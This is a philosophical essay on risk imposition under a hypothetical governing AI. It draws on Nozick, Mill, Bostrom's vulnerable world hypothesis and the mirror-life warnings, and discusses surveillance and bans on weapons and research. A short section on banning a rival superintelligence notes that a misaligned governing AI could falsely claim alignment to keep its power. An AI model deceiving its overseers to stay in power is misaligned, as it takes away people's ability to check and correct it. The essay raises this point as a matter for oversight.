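Smoke from a fire soon reaches the neighbours, but a stored tank of nerve gas can endanger them for years without ever reaching them. Suppose every adult on an island votes to keep such a tank under the town hall, and the islanders destroy it after fifty years without incident. For those fifty years, people on the next island were at risk from a leak, a theft or a change of government, and nobody asked them. Exposing others to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs, is called risk imposition. The islanders' unanimous vote doesn't excuse it, because they can accept a danger only on their own behalf.

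Exposing someone to a risk can wrong them, even if no harm results. If a stranger loads one bullet into a revolver, spins the cylinder, and pulls the trigger against a sleeping man's head, he has wronged the man even if the chamber was empty. But driving to the shops also exposes strangers to a small chance of death, so a universal rule against imposing any risk would forbid nearly everything.

### Prohibit, or permit and compensate

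Nozick tried to solve this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, well before the part of the book that presents his framework for utopia. He asks whether people may cross the boundary around another person without consent if they pay full compensation, enough to leave the victim no worse off. One reason to say no is fear. Someone who hears that a neighbour slipped, broke his arm and collected $2,000 might think him lucky. But if a man says he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does, you will spend the month afraid. People who are never attacked feel this fear too, and nobody compensates them. Nozick therefore thinks a society may ban assault instead of only requiring attackers to compensate their victims.

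He doesn't want to ban every crossing, though, because people would then live in fear of punishment for accidents. Sometimes, also, nobody can tell in advance who the victim will be, or finding them and asking their permission would be more trouble than the act is worth.

Nozick lists three options for acts that only might harm someone. A society can punish the act even if it turns out to be harmless, permit it if the actor compensates anyone who is actually harmed, or permit it if the actor compensates everyone who was exposed to the risk. He can't find a principled level of risk at which to switch from one option to another. Expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, doesn't provide a cutoff because the natural-rights tradition has no minimum harm from which to set one. It holds that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights.

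The value of the activity matters as well. Nozick points out that mines and railways may endanger a passerby as much as compulsory Russian roulette with enough chambers in the gun. People tolerate mines because mining is useful. Somebody has to judge how useful an activity is, and Nozick says no one in a world without government is entitled to do so. An archipelago design has an enforcer that could make these judgements, but the more of them it makes, the more it decides how communities should live.

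Nozick discusses a suggestion by the legal scholar Charles Fried that would avoid many of these judgements. People might all agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death, because each person gains as much freedom as he gives up. This works well for driving, wood stoves and ordinary chemistry, but badly for an island with a doomsday weapon, because the other islands get nothing comparable in return. Nozick notes that the arrangement is also unfair to children who die before they are old enough to impose any risks.

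He adds that people who ban a risky activity for their own safety sometimes owe compensation to those they restrict. If they forbid an epileptic to drive in a society where almost everyone drives, they should make up for the disadvantage, for example by paying for taxis. They owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on others. By this reasoning, islands that stop a poor neighbour from building the only power station it can afford should help it get electricity, but they needn't pay anyone to give up nerve gas.

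Philosophers have attacked this part of the book for decades. In the MIT doctoral thesis *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, Rabinowitz (1978) called Nozick's solution for risky but non-aggressive acts "radically mistaken" and blamed the limits of Nozick's method, which starts from a world without a state. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that the attempt fails at every step. The three options are still useful to people who reject Nozick's theory of the state, since any enforcer has to choose among them.

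### When paying afterwards doesn't work

Liability, which makes people pay for the harm they have done, is usually the most minimal of the three. The enforcer doesn't need to inspect anything until something goes wrong, and each community chooses its own precautions. Its usual weakness is that culprits escape. Nozick notes that a person might go ahead if the gain, multiplied by the chance of getting away with it, is larger than the costs multiplied by the chance of being caught. A governing AI would catch nearly everyone, so this weakness would matter much less. But liability would still fail under any of three conditions.

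An actor may be unable to pay for the harm it causes, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article. Suppose a laboratory owns $50 million in assets and has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would do $10 billion of damage. A precaution costing $10 million a year would remove the danger, and it is worth buying because the expected damage is $100 million a year. But the laboratory can't lose more than its $50 million, so its own expected loss is only $500,000 a year, and it won't buy the precaution. Compulsory insurance would help because an insurer would charge a careless laboratory far more than a careful one, though no insurer could pay for an accident that killed everyone.

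The harm may also be irreversible. Nozick considers paying compensation to the estates of people who die, and letting people sell the right to that money while they are alive so that they get some benefit from it. But a company would buy these rights only if it expected somebody to be around to pay, and nobody would be after the end of civilization.

Finally, the actor may be impossible to deter. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few actors who would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. People who wrongly believe that their experiment is safe can be just as hard to deter, because they don't expect to face any consequences.

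An engineered plague could meet all three conditions. The governing AI would then have to act before the harm, and would need to know about preparations as well as results. Nozick accepts that a high enough chance of serious injury can justify stopping someone before they cause it. But acting early will also stop some people who would never have hurt anybody.

In *On Liberty*, Mill used the sale of poisons as a test case for how far governments may go to prevent crime. He thought governments abuse the power to prevent crime much more easily than the power to punish it, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier. He wrote that it would be right to ban making and selling poison if people used it only for murder, but a ban would also burden its innocent uses. He thought requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase would also go too far, since it would make poison expensive for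 everyone and sometimes impossible to get.

Instead, he would require a label warning of the danger, since no buyer could want to be unaware of it. The seller would record the time of the sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. If there was no prescription, a third person might have to be present. These steps would delay an honest buyer by only a few minutes and would provide evidence if a buyer committed murder.

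This goes about as far as prevention can go without prohibiting anything, and a governing AI could copy it for many dangerous goods. But Mill's register works mainly by making buyers fear detection. It would do little to stop someone who expected to die along with his victims, unless the enforcer read the entries as they came in and intervened when they looked suspicious. The governing AI could do that easily, but it would then need to judge which entries were suspicious.

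### Many small risks

Suppose one island does research that has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. It could probably run for a thousand years without an accident, and the islanders would cite that record as evidence of safety. But the research would cause an expected 800,000 deaths a year. If the island had to compensate everyone exposed, and each person would accept $1,000 a year for a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, it would owe $8 trillion a year. Few projects could pay that, so for risks this large, allowing research on the condition that everyone exposed is compensated comes close to banning it. The $8 trillion also doesn't account for the people who would never be born.

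Small risks are harder to handle because they add up across communities and over time. Suppose each of a thousand communities has a one-in-a-million chance each year of ending civilization. Each community could reasonably call its own risk negligible, but the combined risk is about one in a thousand every year, and the chance that civilization survives 1,000 years is about 37%. The table shows how this changes with the number of communities, assuming the risks are independent and constant.

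| Communities | Chance of surviving 1,000 years at one in a million each per year | Yearly risk each could run if the total is to stay near 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 1 in 1 million |
| 100 | 90% | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 37% | 1 in 100 million |
| 10,000 | Less than 0.01% | 1 in 1 billion |

Having many communities increases this risk when it gives more groups the chance to do something dangerous. If a town splits in two and its scientists keep doing the same work in the same laboratory, the risk hasn't changed. But an archipelago design may give a thousand groups the chance to do dangerous work, where today a few dozen governments might have it.

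A risk limit of one in 100 million would also be nearly impossible to check from experience. At that rate, a thousand communities would average one accident every 100,000 years. The governing AI would have to estimate the risk from its understanding of the work, and the communities would have to trust the estimate. Banning a few kinds of project would leave the AI less to judge.

Even if people could measure the risks, they would still have to divide up the total risk allowed. Nozick says of people who enforce justice privately that others may band together to stop the total from becoming dangerous, but that no group is entitled to pick which enforcers may continue. The enforcers could agree to allocate the rights at random, and perhaps let the holders sell them. But unless the governing AI made the agreement binding on everyone, each would rather leave the cutting back to the others, like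 the communities that had to pay a factory to stop.

### The most optimistic community decides

The calculation above treats every community as equally likely to cause a disaster. In practice, some would be far more willing than others to take a given risk, and the most willing could decide the outcome for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this happens even when everyone means well. If many people could each take some action, and each takes it whenever they judge it to be good for the world, it will happen if even the most optimistic person alone favors it. The more people there are, the more likely that person is to be wrong.

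One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done it and hadn't. Austin reportedly thought a few rabbits would do little harm and provide a touch of home, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

In their model, each agent estimates the value of a project with a random error. When the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single agent goes ahead by mistake about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%. In an archipelago of a thousand communities, even a project three standard deviations below zero goes ahead about 74% of the time, although any one community would misjudge it only about once in 740 tries.

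Agents who understand the problem can correct for it without talking to one another, by acting only when a project looks clearly good, not just better than nothing. They can also pool their evidence or hold a majority vote, which does nearly as well as perfect knowledge in the model with five agents. Deferring to the law works when one law covers everyone who could act. But Bostrom and colleagues point out that when each nation has its own law, the nation with the most optimistic view is the most likely to allow the project. An archipelago design has this problem built in, unless a universal rule covers the project.

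Giving every community a veto would cause the opposite error just as often. By symmetry, a project three standard deviations *above* zero would face at least one mistaken objection 74% of the time. A majority vote avoids both errors, but someone has to decide who votes. Bostrom and colleagues note that if only those able to carry out a project vote, the vote leaves out people who gave up that ability because they thought the project was a bad idea. They also raise the possibility of including everyone the project would affect, which would mean every community if the risk were to all of civilization.

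The obvious objection is that defiance has done a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it isn't clear whether following their principle would have helped in the past. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias toward acting alone was a useful correction. The forum post *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes their concession about history its main argument.

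The objection is strong for most of what communities do. Nozick's filter depends on people trying things that nearly everyone else thinks are foolish, and a general duty to conform would defeat the purpose of having separate islands. But historical cases like Ellsberg's, where people can still debate whether he was right, are much weaker evidence about actions that could end civilization, because nobody would be left to record the worst failures. Requiring collective approval makes most sense when a project's effects would be irreversible and reach everybody.

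### Weapons that stay local

Most weapons don't meet that description. Block and Block (2000) argue in *Toward a Universal Libertarian Theory of Gun (Weapon) Control* that a weapon's legitimacy depends on whether its owner can confine its force to an attacker. On Earth, a bazooka passes this test but a hydrogen bomb doesn't. The result also depends on how crowded the place is. If a thousand people were spread evenly across Jupiter, each could keep an atomic bomb in the basement without threatening anyone. In a world as crowded as a packed phone booth, even a pistol might be impermissible.

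For an archipelago design, this suggests a universal rule based on a weapon's reach. The governing AI could forbid weapons capable of killing people beyond a community's borders and leave rifles and explosives to local rules. Tegmark's universal ban on making weapons is broader. Under a rule based on reach, his gun enthusiasts could have their own sector if their guns stayed in it, the prison sector could ban knives, and a remote island could keep things that would be unacceptable in the middle of a city.

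But distance protects people only while the weapon stays put, and a boat can carry a bomb to a crowded harbour. Block and Block also have trouble deciding when separate parts count as a weapon. They ask whether a nuclear bomb is still a bomb if its trigger is a mile away, or a hundred yards, or an inch. Banning every component would mean banning copper and zinc, which they call absurd, so they rely on context and the opinion of a reasonable person. The governing AI would have to make the same judgement, though it could probably distinguish copper mining from bomb-making.

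Fegley and Dominiak (2021), in *Property Rights and Gun Control*, object that this theory is based on geography rather than on who owns the land, although libertarians normally start with property rights. They also reject Block and Block's claim that, if subjective views count at all, the fears of people who feel threatened should settle whether possessing a weapon is aggression. They seem right on this second point, because if fear alone were enough, a community could disarm or shut down any neighbour it found frightening. Paying people for moral outrage creates the same problem. The rule needs to depend on an estimate of the danger, and the neighbours' fear can at most be a reason to make one.

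### Weapons that reach outside

The case for a universal ban is much stronger for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Block and Block consider an artist who wants a live hydrogen bomb in a city basement only to contemplate it. They would let him have the casing but not the bomb, because he can't limit the harm to himself.

Governments today would say they keep weapons of mass destruction to deter attack by threatening retaliation. This is a serious argument in a world without a reliable enforcer. But if the governing AI can stop any community from invading another, a community gives up very little by going without nuclear weapons. The ban on war therefore makes the ban on these weapons easier to justify. The weapons ban also helps enforce the ban on war, because the AI might not be able to stop a war in time if the war began with a hidden plague.

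Block and Block's theory is weakest on accidents. They would allow nuclear power stations and laboratories that experiment with deadly viruses, because these aren't weapons, and because banning everything with an uncontainable worst case would also ban aircraft and roofless baseball stadiums. But a falling aircraft kills hundreds of people at most, while an escaped virus could kill millions, whether or not the people who grew it meant to use it as a weapon. A rule meant to prevent catastrophe has to be based on how far the damage could spread and how likely it is, whatever the owner's purpose.

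### Research and mirror life

Research that produces information creates a further problem. A community can lock up a weapon, but a published discovery can reach every other island within minutes, and nobody can recall it. Secrecy is hard to combine with the right to leave, because a scientist who moves away takes what she knows with her. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and all of them kept it secret. Then, as Bostrom and colleagues recount, the staff of *The Progressive* magazine pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

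Bostrom describes what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make from glass, metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted his colleagues to stop publishing. Few would have listened unless he told them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. If a government had banned nuclear physics, unemployed physicists would have wondered what was so dangerous, and some would have worked it out.

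Scientists were able to warn about mirror life early and in public. All known life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids and its DNA and RNA from "right-handed" nucleotides, and a mirror organism would reverse both. In December 2024, 38 scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, warning that nobody should create one (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). Some of them had long hoped to make mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the bacteria posed a major risk.

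They feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would often fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and that the viruses and many of the predators that attack ordinary bacteria would not attack them. They could not rule out deadly infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Countermeasures would probably protect only some people and places, because nobody could deploy them across all ecosystems. The group stressed that its analysis was uncertain and that the ability to make such an organism was probably at least a decade away.

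A laboratory's promise to contain mirror bacteria wouldn't be enough to protect other communities. Scientists could engineer the bacteria to depend on a substance that doesn't exist in nature, but evolution or human error could defeat this safeguard, and someone could remove it on purpose. Accidents happen even in high-containment laboratories. Once one group had published a method, others could repeat it. So a community that made mirror bacteria for harmless reasons would expose all the others to its own mistakes and to those of anyone who copied it.

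"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" recommends that research aimed at creating mirror bacteria not be permitted, that funders refuse to pay for it, and that governments consider monitoring purchases of certain ingredients. Such monitoring would resemble Mill's poison register, and companies that make DNA to order can screen requests in a similar way. The paper also recommends preventing anyone from making a few key precursors, which is a supporting rule. But it proposes no new restrictions on mirror molecules made for other purposes, such as longer-lasting drugs, and says that much research on synthetic cells should continue.

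Scientists have since tried to turn the warning into something more binding. Some of them reported in Think Global Health that researchers, funders and policymakers had signed a statement that mirror life should not be created unless future research convincingly shows that it wouldn't pose severe risks. They also called for durable policy, saying that self-restraint by scientists wasn't enough because a determined bad actor would be hard to stop once the technology existed. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with "Mirror Life"* (Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel, October 2025) comments on a workshop about the biosafety and biosecurity of mirror life. But statements and workshops don't bind people who stay away from them, and the curse is mostly about people who disagree with the majority.

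One reason to hesitate about a ban on mirror life is that the danger is a prediction about an organism that doesn't exist. If the prediction is wrong, people will have given up a field of research for nothing. A broad ban could also scare scientists away from related work that its supporters want to protect. And the more governments do to enforce it, the more they may advertise mirror life to people who want to cause harm. The forum post *Biological risk from the mirror world* argues instead that people can avoid the threat only if there is common knowledge of it. This seems right while the technology is a decade or more away, because a warning then reaches many scientists who might have drifted into the work and gives a would-be attacker little he can use. The argument would be much less persuasive if the organism were easy to make.

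The uncertainty is a weaker objection than it seems, because the ban would give up so little. Adamala and colleagues expect only limited benefits from mirror bacteria, since chemists can make mirror molecules by other means. Their proposed ban would also end if compelling evidence of safety appeared, and researchers could look for some of that evidence by studying how mirror molecules affect the immune system, without building an organism. If the island that most wanted mirror bacteria had to wait twenty years for permission, it would lose very little, while the other islands would avoid a danger they might not survive. Few other research projects combine such small benefits with such a large danger. A universal ban on all dangerous biology would give up more, because much of that biology also produces vaccines.

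### A rival superintelligence

Tegmark's benevolent dictator and his Gatekeeper both forbid people to build another superintelligence. Communities should want to hear the reasons for this ban, because it stops people from building what may be the most useful technology ever invented and protects the enforcer's own position. The reasons are worth giving even though the ban can look obvious, especially to a reader who expects a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone.

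One reason is that a group that builds a rival will usually believe it has solved alignment, and it may be wrong. With a thousand communities, the first group to build one is likely to be the one that most overestimates its own solution. Liability doesn't help if the rival kills everyone or replaces the enforcer.

The other reason for the ban applies even if the rival does exactly what its makers want. A community with its own superintelligence could resist the governing AI, and might then invade its neighbours or keep its members from leaving. The ban therefore supports all the other rules. Nozick's closest argument concerns protection companies. In his account of how a state could arise, one company comes to dominate an area and forbids others to enforce justice by their own methods. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that he justifies this by the enormous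 risk that rival enforcement would place on everyone else, through open conflict or fear of it, and that he requires the company to compensate those it restricts.

The ban on building a superintelligence would leave every community dependent on the governing AI for any cure or discovery that only a superintelligence could produce. Compensation would therefore have to mean more than protection, which everyone already gets, even though Nozick's principle might seem to require nothing further because building a superintelligence isn't a normal part of life. The ban would be much harder to defend if the governing AI kept those cures and discoveries to itself or gave them only to communities it liked.

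The strongest argument against the ban is that the first superintelligence might be flawed. If its makers got something subtly wrong, a second system built by different people might be the best hope of finding the mistake, and a permanent ban would prevent anyone from building one. A narrower ban would cover only systems able to overpower or evade the enforcer, and would leave weaker AI to local rules. Communities could then build their own systems to check the governing AI's work. But someone has to judge how capable a system will be before its makers finish it, and the governing AI may be the only one able to do that well.

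The communities could also treat the ban as Adamala and colleagues treat mirror life, and lift it if the evidence changed and most communities agreed. The governing AI would be a good source of evidence about mirror life, but a much worse one about whether people should build its rival. An aligned AI wouldn't try to keep its position for its own sake, but a misaligned one that hoped to stay in power would claim the same about itself, so the communities would need some evidence that didn't come from the governing AI.

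## The vulnerable world argument for monitoring everyone

The governing AI could enforce a ban on mirror life fairly easily, because scientists saw the danger early and very few people could make the organism. It could watch some laboratories and some chemical orders, and leave everybody else alone. But a dangerous discovery might come without warning and be something anyone could use. Bostrom's 2019 paper is built around that possibility and contains the best-known argument for watching everyone all the time. If he is right, an archipelago design can still have few universal rules, but they would have to reach far into everyone's life.

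### Black balls

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can take balls out of the urn but can't put them back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one by luck rather than wise policy.

Bostrom's main example is a world in which a piece of glass, some metal and a battery are enough to make a nuclear bomb, and Szilard can't keep this secret. Governments might then try to remove the ingredients. They couldn't get rid of metal. They could ban glassmaking and seize windowpanes, but shards would lie around for years, and some people would hide their batteries before the police arrived. Nihilists, extortionists, people seeking revenge and a few who only wanted to see what would happen would destroy many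 cities. The survivors would leave the cities and live without electricity, under governments that relied on paid informants, raids on homes and on-the-spot executions for owning forbidden materials.

Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody has the means to build a bomb. Survivors would still pass on the knowledge of how to build one, so the danger would return when their descendants relearned how to make sheet glass.

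Real nuclear weapons are hard to make because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. By contrast, the physicist Michael Nielsen estimates in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 if it could be bought as wholesale electricity and converted efficiently. Before physicists understood the atom, nobody could have known that a bomb would need such scarce materials.

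The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. In Bostrom's more exact version, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". This condition is his name for the present world order, and it has three features.

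First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing. They can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes. Second, global governance is also limited. No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems or protects global commons, particularly when vital national security interests are at stake. Third, people and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, known as the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them.

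Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. With 8 billion people alive, 15% is 1.2 billion deaths, which as a share of population is more than twice the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The Great Depression, by comparison, cut world GDP by an estimated 15% or less. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to identify disasters bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He thinks even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would want much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

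His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Technology will keep developing.
2. If it does, and the world stays semi-anarchic, some discovery will eventually make devastation extremely likely.
3. Milder measures, such as secrecy, control of materials, deterrence and changing people's motives, can't protect the world against every such discovery.
4. Extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance could protect it against most of them, and some discoveries would require both.
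5. Once a danger is visible, it may be too late to build either.
6. So people have a reason to build both in advance, and the reason is stronger the more likely the second premise is to be true.

This argument starts from a semi-anarchic world, and a governing AI mostly ends that condition. The AI provides global governance, since it can stop wars and make every community keep an agreement, and it could probably also police everyone if it had to. How much policing it has to do depends on what kind of black ball people might draw.

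### What four kinds of danger require

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities by how the damage happens, and only one of his four types is a reason to watch individuals everywhere.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Who causes the damage | What the governing AI must watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful states | Arsenals and arms factories |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Very many ordinary people | Total emissions, mostly afterwards |
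| 0 | Surprising strangelets | Well-meaning scientists | Plans for unprecedented experiments |
| 1 | Easy nukes | Anyone who wants to | Possibly everyone |

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. By the mid-1960s, each superpower could expect to be able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because its enemy couldn't find all its missile submarines. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track, one explosion could destroy other warheads over a much larger area, and nobody could detect a launch. The side that struck first would then have survived almost unharmed, and fear of being attacked first might have been enough to start a war.

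Bostrom's remedy is to dismantle all the weapons and inspect as intrusively as necessary to stop anyone from rebuilding them, or to let the global authority keep the only arsenal. In an archipelago, this would mean arms control between communities, much like the ban on weapons that reach outside them. Inspectors would visit arsenals and factories, not private homes. The ban on war would also remove most of the temptation to strike first. Watching private citizens would do little to help, and he suspects it might even make such wars more likely, since the bloodiest ones have depended on governments that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

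Races to build something dangerous belong in the same category. Before the first nuclear test, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculated that it wouldn't. Bostrom asks what would have happened if they had found a 1% chance and needed ten more years of study to be sure. They would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. Under a governing AI that covers every community, nobody has a rival to race against, so people could wait the ten years.

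A Type-2b vulnerability arises when ordinary motives lead nearly everyone to do a little damage, and the combined harm is devastating. Bostrom's example is a planet several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, where the temperature rises by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. He also imagines an act that saves each person who does it some fraction of their income but devastates civilization if half the world does it. He thinks half the world might well do it for less than 1% of their income. If the threshold were 1%, making people altruistic enough to double it would help only in the narrow range of cases where the act saves between 1% and 2%.

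Still, with this type, it is mostly enough to hold people accountable afterward. Dangerous emissions take years to build up, the governing AI can charge polluters later, and it doesn't matter if a few polluters escape the charge. The AI could charge each community per unit emitted, at a much higher rate than the real climate requires. Bostrom's "runaway mob," which grows as it goes and kills anyone who refuses to join, is an exception. If some invention made criminal gangs spread like that, the governing AI might have to watch people closely enough to break up the gangs while they were small.

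A Type-0 vulnerability is a technology with a hidden risk of accidental catastrophe. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to yield 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one isotope of lithium wouldn't contribute to the explosion. The fallout poisoned people on islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom says we were lucky that the scientists made their mistake in this calculation and not in the earlier one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. His clearer example is a particle physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the whole planet into strange matter. Physicists think the chance of this is negligible, but their analysis could contain an error like the one about lithium.

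To protect against hidden accidents, the governing AI would need to review research that creates conditions with no precedent in nature. It would need access to some laboratories but not to homes. Its review would have to be better than the scientists' own, because in Bostrom's Type-0 cases even people who cooperate perfectly would go ahead, wrongly believing that the benefits outweighed the risks. A committee of human experts could easily make the same mistake, but a superintelligence might not, so Type-0 is where a governing AI has the largest advantage over any human government.

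The remaining vulnerability, Type-1, is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still make the world vulnerable. Bostrom considers a bomb of a few kilotons that five semi-skilled people could build in a year. Most cities would probably survive in that world, so it may not count as vulnerable. But if the same team could spend the year making a disease that killed billions from a single release, civilization would probably last only a few years. Both the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

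Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, which would be more than 8,000 people today. If each of them could kill 150,000 others, they would reach his threshold without coordinating. They might act from hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity, and after the first attack they would have an example to copy. Because they could not be deterred, someone would have to stop them before they acted.

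Even this doesn't always mean watching everybody. A new technology may need rare skills or equipment for its first few years, when screening the people who work in a certain kind of laboratory could be enough. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could sell synthetic DNA as a service, so that nobody else would need their own DNA synthesis machine. Universal monitoring is necessary only if the ingredients are widely available, the knowledge is public, one person or a small group can do enormous damage, the preparations can take place in an ordinary home, and no adequate defence exists. Nuclear weapons that were easy to make would meet these conditions immediately, but a mirror organism would not meet them for a long time, if ever.

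### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon" is named after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate without the inmate knowing. In Bostrom's version, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI programs classify what the wearer's hands are doing and what objects are nearby. If something looks suspicious, the recording goes to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own, which include most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human supervisors watch the officers for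 abuse.

Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how else people might use the system. He offers the details only as an illustration. In one variation, the AI sends an anonymous recording to 100 random citizens, and the authorities see it only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation.

Bostrom also claims that if the price fell to around US$140 a person each year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP. He doesn't say which measure of GDP he means. The world had about 7.7 billion people in 2019, so the total would have been about $1.08 trillion. That is about 1.2% of that year's world GDP at market exchange rates, which was a little under $90 trillion. It is less than 1% at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries and puts world GDP well over $120 trillion. Growth and inflation have since brought the share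 at market rates close to 1%.

The difference hardly matters for the argument, because a government that would pay 1% for this would probably pay 1.2%. Bostrom's claim that the system might save money overall matters more, because the savings come from using it against ordinary crime, which would let governments spend less on police, courts and prisons. Anyone who defends the cost this way is therefore assuming that the system will do much more than prevent catastrophe.

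Bostrom thinks governments without a full Panopticon might imprison anyone who seemed to have more than a 1% chance of trying to destroy a city. At exactly 1%, that would mean locking up 99 innocent people for each real plotter. He expects the public would strongly support this after a few great cities had been destroyed. A milder policy would put tags only on people on a watchlist, or keep them away from the equipment needed for an attack.

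A governing AI wouldn't need the stations or the officers, because it could interpret every recording itself, and no human would have to see one. This would be an improvement for anyone who objects to strangers watching them undress. But there would also be no officers to refuse an order or tell a journalist what the system was doing.

### The delinquent island

Bostrom's strongest statement about communities concerns a disease that could kill billions after one malicious release. In that case, he says, every state would need to monitor its citizens continuously or prevent misuse in some other way with virtually perfect reliability. A state that refused because it valued freedom or had a constitutional right to privacy would be "a delinquent member of the international community". He compares such a state, however well it governed itself otherwise, to a failed state that shelters pirates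 and terrorists.

Suppose an island of 5,000 people refuses the tags because its religion forbids wearing electronic devices. A unanimous vote wouldn't excuse them, just as it didn't excuse the tank of nerve gas. They might point out that if one person in a million is dangerous, there is only about a 1-in-200 chance that any of them is, but that argument works only if the population never changes. People can move between islands, and someone planning to kill billions would want to live on the one without monitoring. If the governing AI exempted that island, it would in effect exempt everyone willing to move there.

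The island could keep the tags off its members by closing its borders to newcomers and searching people and cargo on the way out. But this would limit their contact with the rest of the world, and it wouldn't stop a disease spread through the air or by migrating birds. It also wouldn't stop someone born there who later turned murderous. So Bostrom is right about this case, and Kukathas's associations would lose a large part of what they exist to protect.

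But the case depends on the disease already being possible to make. If nobody knows how to make it, the island that refuses tags exposes its neighbours to a danger that may never exist. Mill allowed society to act against a "definite risk of damage", and an undiscovered weapon hardly counts as definite. It is easier to defend an island that refuses to prepare for monitoring before the weapon exists than one that refuses monitoring once it does.

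### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom offers no verdict on whether surveillance and global governance would be good overall, though readers often take the paper as a proposal to build the Panopticon. He admits that these measures could help despots survive rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its beliefs, make people bland and guarded, and create a world government that could never be replaced if it went wrong. He also says whether the hypothesis is true is an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it's false. He would begin with narrower steps, such as tracking key biological materials and checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff.

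The power Bostrom asks for is also limited. The policing should reliably stop acts that a very large supermajority of people strongly reject. The global authority should solve coordination problems where failure would mean devastation, but it needn't make states cooperate on anything else. He doesn't require the global authority to be fully legitimate, since one dominant superpower would be enough for the hypothesis.

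These limits suit a governing AI with a short list of rules, but the supermajority test protects small communities poorly. One percent of 8 billion people is 80 million, so a community could have millions of members and still have its way of life strongly rejected by 99% of humanity. Mill's Mormons were a far smaller minority. A nation that governs only itself can treat overwhelming disapproval as a rough sign that an act is harmful, but in an archipelago, where people move apart because they disapprove of one another, the same disapproval may show only that an island is unusual. The test would also need to require that the act threatens a catastrophe for outsiders, and that condition would decide nearly every case.

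The monitoring equipment can also do more than a narrow mandate allows. A tag that can recognize someone assembling a bomb can also recognize someone praying. Only the governing AI's rules would limit this power, whereas a shallower monitoring system couldn't exceed its limits even if the rules changed.

### Steering technology

The premise that technology will keep developing is hard to deny, and Bostrom thinks that stopping all invention would be a catastrophe. But people can slow some kinds of research and speed up others. Bostrom calls this differential technological development and supports it. He suggests, for example, that nobody should work on cheaper ways of enriching uranium with lasers. If destruction has a lasting advantage, he expects this approach to buy time but not to solve the problem.

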